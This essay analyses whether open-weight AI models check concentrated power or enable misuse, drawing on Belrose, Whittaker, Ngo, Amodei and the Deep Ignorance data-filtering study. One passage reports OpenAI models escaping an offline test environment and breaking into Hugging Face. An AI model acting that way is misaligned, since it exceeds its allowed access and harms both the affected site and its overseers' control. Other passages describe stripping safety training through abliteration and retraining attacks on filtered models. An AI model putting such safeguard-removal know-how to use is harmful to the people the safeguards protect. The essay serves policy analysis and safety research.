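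Others in the debate defended a temporary pause as a first step towards international regulation. Belrose replied that they could not assume regulation would follow, and asked whether a pause without it would be worse than nothing. This is a strong objection to a plan that depends on a later treaty, but a weaker one to a short pause that is worth having on its own.

Belrose supported some regulation, including rules based on testing models for dangerous capabilities and the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for legal liability aimed at runaway gains in AI capability. She was open to American efforts to slow down other countries, depending on the details, and thought slowing AI in general was more reasonable than a moratorium. Enforcing these measures also requires authority, so she and her critics disagreed about how much authority is safe.

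Pope argued that if every new use of AI needed approval from a panel free to judge whether it was "appropriate", whoever controlled the panel would gain enormous power. To limit that power, he preferred a panel that could rule only on specific safety concerns, using measurements as objective as possible, and whose decisions were subject to oversight and appeal. He also wanted governments to ban themselves from using AI for mass censorship, and to give people a "right to refuse simulation" to protect them from manipulation.

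### Tyranny, market dominance and value lock-in

Power can become concentrated in ways that call for different remedies. In a tyranny, rulers can coerce people who cannot remove them. In market dominance, a few companies control a product others depend on, though courts and governments may still be able to restrain them. In value lock-in, one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time because nobody can displace those who hold it. Lock-in does not require a tyrant, since an elected majority could build its values into institutions that later generations cannot change.

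Belrose's posts in the pause debate are about tyranny. Because she fears a permanent tyranny, her argument also covers a tyrant locking in their values, but she does not discuss other routes to lock-in or make an argument about market dominance. Her remarks on fast takeoff are about AI systems themselves gaining power. Their owners would gain that power only if the systems stayed obedient, and she thinks alignment is most likely to fail in a fast takeoff.

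Brookings' commentary *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) is mainly concerned with market dominance. It argues that large technology companies built closed businesses on top of the open internet and now hope to do the same with AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski worries that market power is turning into political power. He argues that a company that controls access to the most advanced AI can begin to see itself as the technology's governor, however good its intentions.

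The closest recent counterpart to Pope's argument is *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay whose author works on AI safety and wrote it after a discussion with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The author agrees that greater intelligence takes ever more computing power, data and electricity, and fears that concentration of power could be the "default path". Unlike Pope, the author does not argue that AI will be easy to control, and worries that power could end up with AI systems as well as with a few companies or governments. People might hand it over for economic or military advantage. The author points to the McCarthy era, when there were real Soviet spies but Americans gave up freedoms they later wished they had kept. The author wants investment in safeguards, but thinks people would lose their liberty if they pursued perfect safety.

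Belrose discussed AI safety and development on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in an episode released on 17 November 2024. She has said little publicly about pauses or concentrated power since then, and is not known to have changed her view. Her probability estimates date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the model under discussion.

Readers of *All Watched Over* on LessWrong doubted that AI would stay widely distributed. One argued that market forces will drive people to hand decisions to AI systems that are better at making them. The author replied that people can choose how much independence to give AI systems and can keep the economy centred on what humans value. A reader answered that people can pursue either good relationships or money and power, but only gains in money and power keep compounding. Preventing this would take coordination, which the reader thought would be harder in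 a decentralised world. The choice the author describes therefore holds only if someone can stop people who choose differently, which brings back Belrose's worry about who does the enforcing.

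## Whether open weights check concentrated power, and at what risk

A developer who publishes a model's weights spreads capability without needing an authority to enforce the distribution. In a 2023 comment on the EA Forum, Belrose saw a plausible case that publishing weights reduces the risk of "foom", or fast takeoff, by distributing capability more widely. She thought transparency also improves security. She considered misuse a real worry but "generally exaggerated", and she favoured open source fairly strongly as a matter of principle. Overall she was inclined to be "in favor of it but with reservations", and felt the same about laboratories publishing research that makes AI more capable.

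She returned to the subject in two conversations with the writer Robert Wright. The first, *Inside the Mind of AI* (2024), recorded that January, has a subscriber segment titled "Why Nora supports open-source AI". Wright's site dates the second, *Interpreting AI's Acceleration*, to February 2024, but its discussion of chain-of-thought reasoning as a cause of AI's latest acceleration fits February 2025 better. Its subscriber segments include "To open source or not to open source AI?" and "Two roads to AI authoritarianism".

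Belrose's comment was about one system getting far ahead, but the same spread of capability could also limit a company or government that wanted lasting control. How much it helps depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones and how fast AI is improving. If open models trail by six months and capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the best open model. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Both rates are invented, but they show why open weights do more to balance power when progress is gradual than once a sudden takeoff has begun. Belrose's argument is therefore strongest if publishing weights makes a sudden takeoff less likely.

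### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3's debut prompted an industry campaign to defend open weights. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models.

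Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, traces the campaign to another event that month. OpenAI models in an internal test escaped from an offline environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face said that a closed model refused to help with the response, and that the company detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. This is a good example of the independence open weights can give, because the company could defend itself without a rival's permission. But closed-model developers could have met the same need by giving trusted defenders fuller access.

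On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. EleutherAI signed it, and Google and OpenAI added their names after publication. The letter argues that open weights create competition, which stops the gains from AI being "concentrated in a few hands", and that they free customers from depending on a single provider. It also warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

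Many of the signatories had commercial reasons to agree. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had reasons to disagree, and two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both were warning about open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among the critics who thought extra scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

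Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's reply that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The journalist Mike Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company still wanted to prohibit whatever makes those models good.

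An open model that stays close to the frontier by distilling closed models is not fully independent of them. US officials had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation and that some credited Moonshot's technical innovations. If the officials were right, a successful crackdown on distillation would widen the gap between open and closed models.

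### What stays concentrated

Meredith Whittaker (2026), president of the messaging service Signal, argues in *Open Source* that open models leave the main sources of power where they were. Training them still takes huge amounts of data, labour and computing power, and large companies still have the distribution networks and set the technical standards. She thinks people have wrongly transferred the reputation of open-source software, which arguably did decentralise power, to AI. She accepts that open models are useful. A factory can run one without sending confidential data to a cloud company, and Signal uses a small one to find faces that users want to blur.

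Nvidia's agreement later in 2026 to buy Hugging Face supports her point about distribution (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, so the deal shows that companies that supply the hardware can also gain control of the sites that share open models.

Whittaker's argument is stronger against the industry letter than against Belrose. The letter promises broad competition, which requires many companies to have a real chance of success. Belrose fears tyranny, and if people have capable models that nobody can switch off, they may be able to resist it without an equal share of the market. They would still need hardware to run those models, and a government that controlled the data centres could deny it to them.

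The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case for independence in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026. He wrote that open weights could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". But he estimated that closed models had stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years, and noted that people who download a model can use it but can't advance the frontier themselves. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing weights, users would keep the models they had and fall steadily further behind.

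Other estimates of the lag differ. Perrigo gives three to six months, and Willison (2026), in *Oxide and Friends*, thought Kimi K3 stood "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models. A shorter lag makes open weights a better check on power, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare before criminals have the same capability.

Open weights are even less of a check on a government that keeps its best model secret. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian state will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its people, and he pointed out that it could train a secret model for its army and security services alone. Published models could also help smaller dictatorships. Pope had warned that AI could read everyone's messages and pick out forbidden opinions. A government could do this with an open model, and no foreign company could cut off its access.

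### Attackers and defenders

Belrose's view that people exaggerate misuse depends partly on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo generally favours open source and considers it essential to interpretability research, but he expects offence to heavily outpace defence in the long term. He argued that AI will speed up science, which will produce new weapons of mass destruction. In his view, defenders may manage to protect infrastructure, but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. He thought people worried too much about terrorists and too little about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions.

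Biderman is more optimistic about computer security. *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), a collection of podcast quotations, records her saying she saw no reason to believe wide access to AI would favour attackers over defenders in the long run. She added that giving defenders these technologies increases security on average. Her view is compatible with Ngo's worry, because a company can often repair its software in days, but nobody can repair the human immune system that way. Amodei drew the same contrast, fearing that capable models might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case.

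Biderman said that if the aim were to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should develop frontier models, and that AI should become "less agentic", meaning less able to pursue goals on its own.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) expects defenders to do well because they outnumber attackers, own far more computing hardware and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so defenders have more to gain from a new tool. He admits that attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing their safety training and retraining them for hacking, but he still wants American laboratories to publish more weights.

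The autumn of 2026 provided an early test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that appeared in August, had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos about four months earlier, in April, and warned of severe consequences if such abilities spread. A few weeks before this article, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it.

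A disclosure is often a success for defenders, because someone has found a flaw and reported it. Users are still at risk until they install the fix. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, though a criminal would still have to attract victims to such a site. So far the evidence fits Lambert's expectation of an expensive period of repairs better than predictions of disaster, but a few months of evidence is too little to settle a claim like Biderman's about the long run.

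Alexander is neutral on open weights because he expects governments to react before misuse becomes catastrophic. He argued that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that the first deaths would lead to a panic and a ban. This argument depends on attacks being frequent. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose, using invented rates, that each doubling took two months and that someone attempted a serious attack once every three years on average. Governments would have 18 months to react, but there would be a 61% chance of no attempt in that time. Alexander acknowledged this weakness and replied that AI would probably increase the number of attempts, and that hacking would alarm governments anyway. A ban would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded.

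Belrose's reason for expecting defenders to win is in tension with her support for open weights. Replying to a critic of "AI is easy to control", she called the evidence on offence and defence mixed, but weakly expected defence to have the advantage, "mainly through centralization-of-power effects". She argued that good people have kept rogue people more or less under control for millennia. The critic replied by citing the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans, in which the powerful did the harm.

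If open weights spread power, they weaken the centralisation that Belrose expects to protect people. If governments and large companies stay far ahead because they own most of the hardware, defence is easier but open weights do less to restrain them. She could consistently hope for a middle outcome in which ordinary people have models good enough to avoid depending on one company, and accountable governments have enough extra computing power to stop attackers. Those governments would have to stay accountable while they hold that advantage, and her argument about permanent tyranny gives reasons to doubt that they always will.

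### Easy control for anyone who downloads a model

Belrose's case that AI is easy to control also bears on misuse, because someone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to behave differently. She made this point herself when a critic compared a neural network to an enormous compiled program. Given a trillion weights, she replied, "I can fine tune that network to do a lot of stuff." Criminals can do the same, so the easier AI is to control, the more useful it becomes to them, even though it is also less likely to act against its users.

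Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous facts. Users can remove the refusals without removing the knowledge, a process sometimes called "abliteration". Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, so a user doesn't need to know how to remove them.

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried a different safeguard, filtering the training data to keep models from learning about biological threats. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full text collection, and others from versions without documents related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues credit Biderman with the original idea and thank Belrose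 for discussions.

The filter first looked for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then checked the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones. This classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training collection.

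The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They had to discard many questions because models could guess the answers. On the original test, for example, choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time. When the researchers presented each answer option separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

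They then attacked their own models by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of the biology text, over 10,000 steps. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, but the filtered models' scores stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. They think good training data would be harder to get, since building the question set and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000.

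Filtering failed as a safeguard when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which filtered models used about as readily as the unfiltered one did. A second method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. Filtering may therefore help most against people who cannot find or understand the dangerous material themselves.

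The result only partly supports Belrose's optimism about misuse. Filtering works on precise facts that come from a small share of the training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it does not reliably prevent general tendencies such as abusive language. Filtering is also likely to be harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. The team also did not test any model close to Kimi K3 in size or ability.

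### Weighing the two risks

EleutherAI has judged releases mainly by the safety research they allow. For the two dangers considered here, the trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let p be the amount by which release lowers the probability of lasting concentrated control, and q the amount by which it raises the probability of catastrophic misuse. Let C and M be how bad those two outcomes are. Release is better when

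p × C > q × M.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that release lowers the chance of lasting concentrated control from 5% to 4% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 1.5%. Then p is one percentage point and q is half a point, so release is better if the two outcomes are equally bad, and stays better as long as lasting control is more than half as bad as catastrophic misuse. The table changes one assumption at a time, also using invented numbers.

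| Assumption | p (points) | q (points) | Release is better if C is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × M |
| Open models trail too far to restrain the leaders much | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 × M |
| Biology strongly favours attackers, so misuse rises to 3% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 × M |
| Filtering halves the added misuse | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 × M |
| Half of misuse catastrophes lead to permanent emergency rule | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 × M |

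If the two outcomes are equally bad, the verdict changes only in the second and third cases. The second is close to Whittaker's view of what open models can do about concentrated power, and the third reflects Ngo's and Amodei's views on biology. The values of C and M matter just as much. Someone who thinks a tyranny would eventually fall, but that a pandemic could end civilisation, should require a much larger p before supporting release. Belrose calls permanent tyranny an existential catastrophe, which puts C close to the highest value M could take.

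The answer can also differ from one model to the next. Testing before release, which Amodei wants and Belrose supported in 2023, could identify models with an unusually large q. In case open models caught up with closed ones, Ngo suggested another compromise that would require developers to let defenders use a model for a fixed period before publishing its weights. If the delay reduced p to 0.8 points and q to 0.3, release would be better whenever C was more than 0.375 times M, a lower threshold than in the starting case. Ngo wanted the length of the delay fixed in advance because he expected red tape and special interests to bog down an open-ended process.
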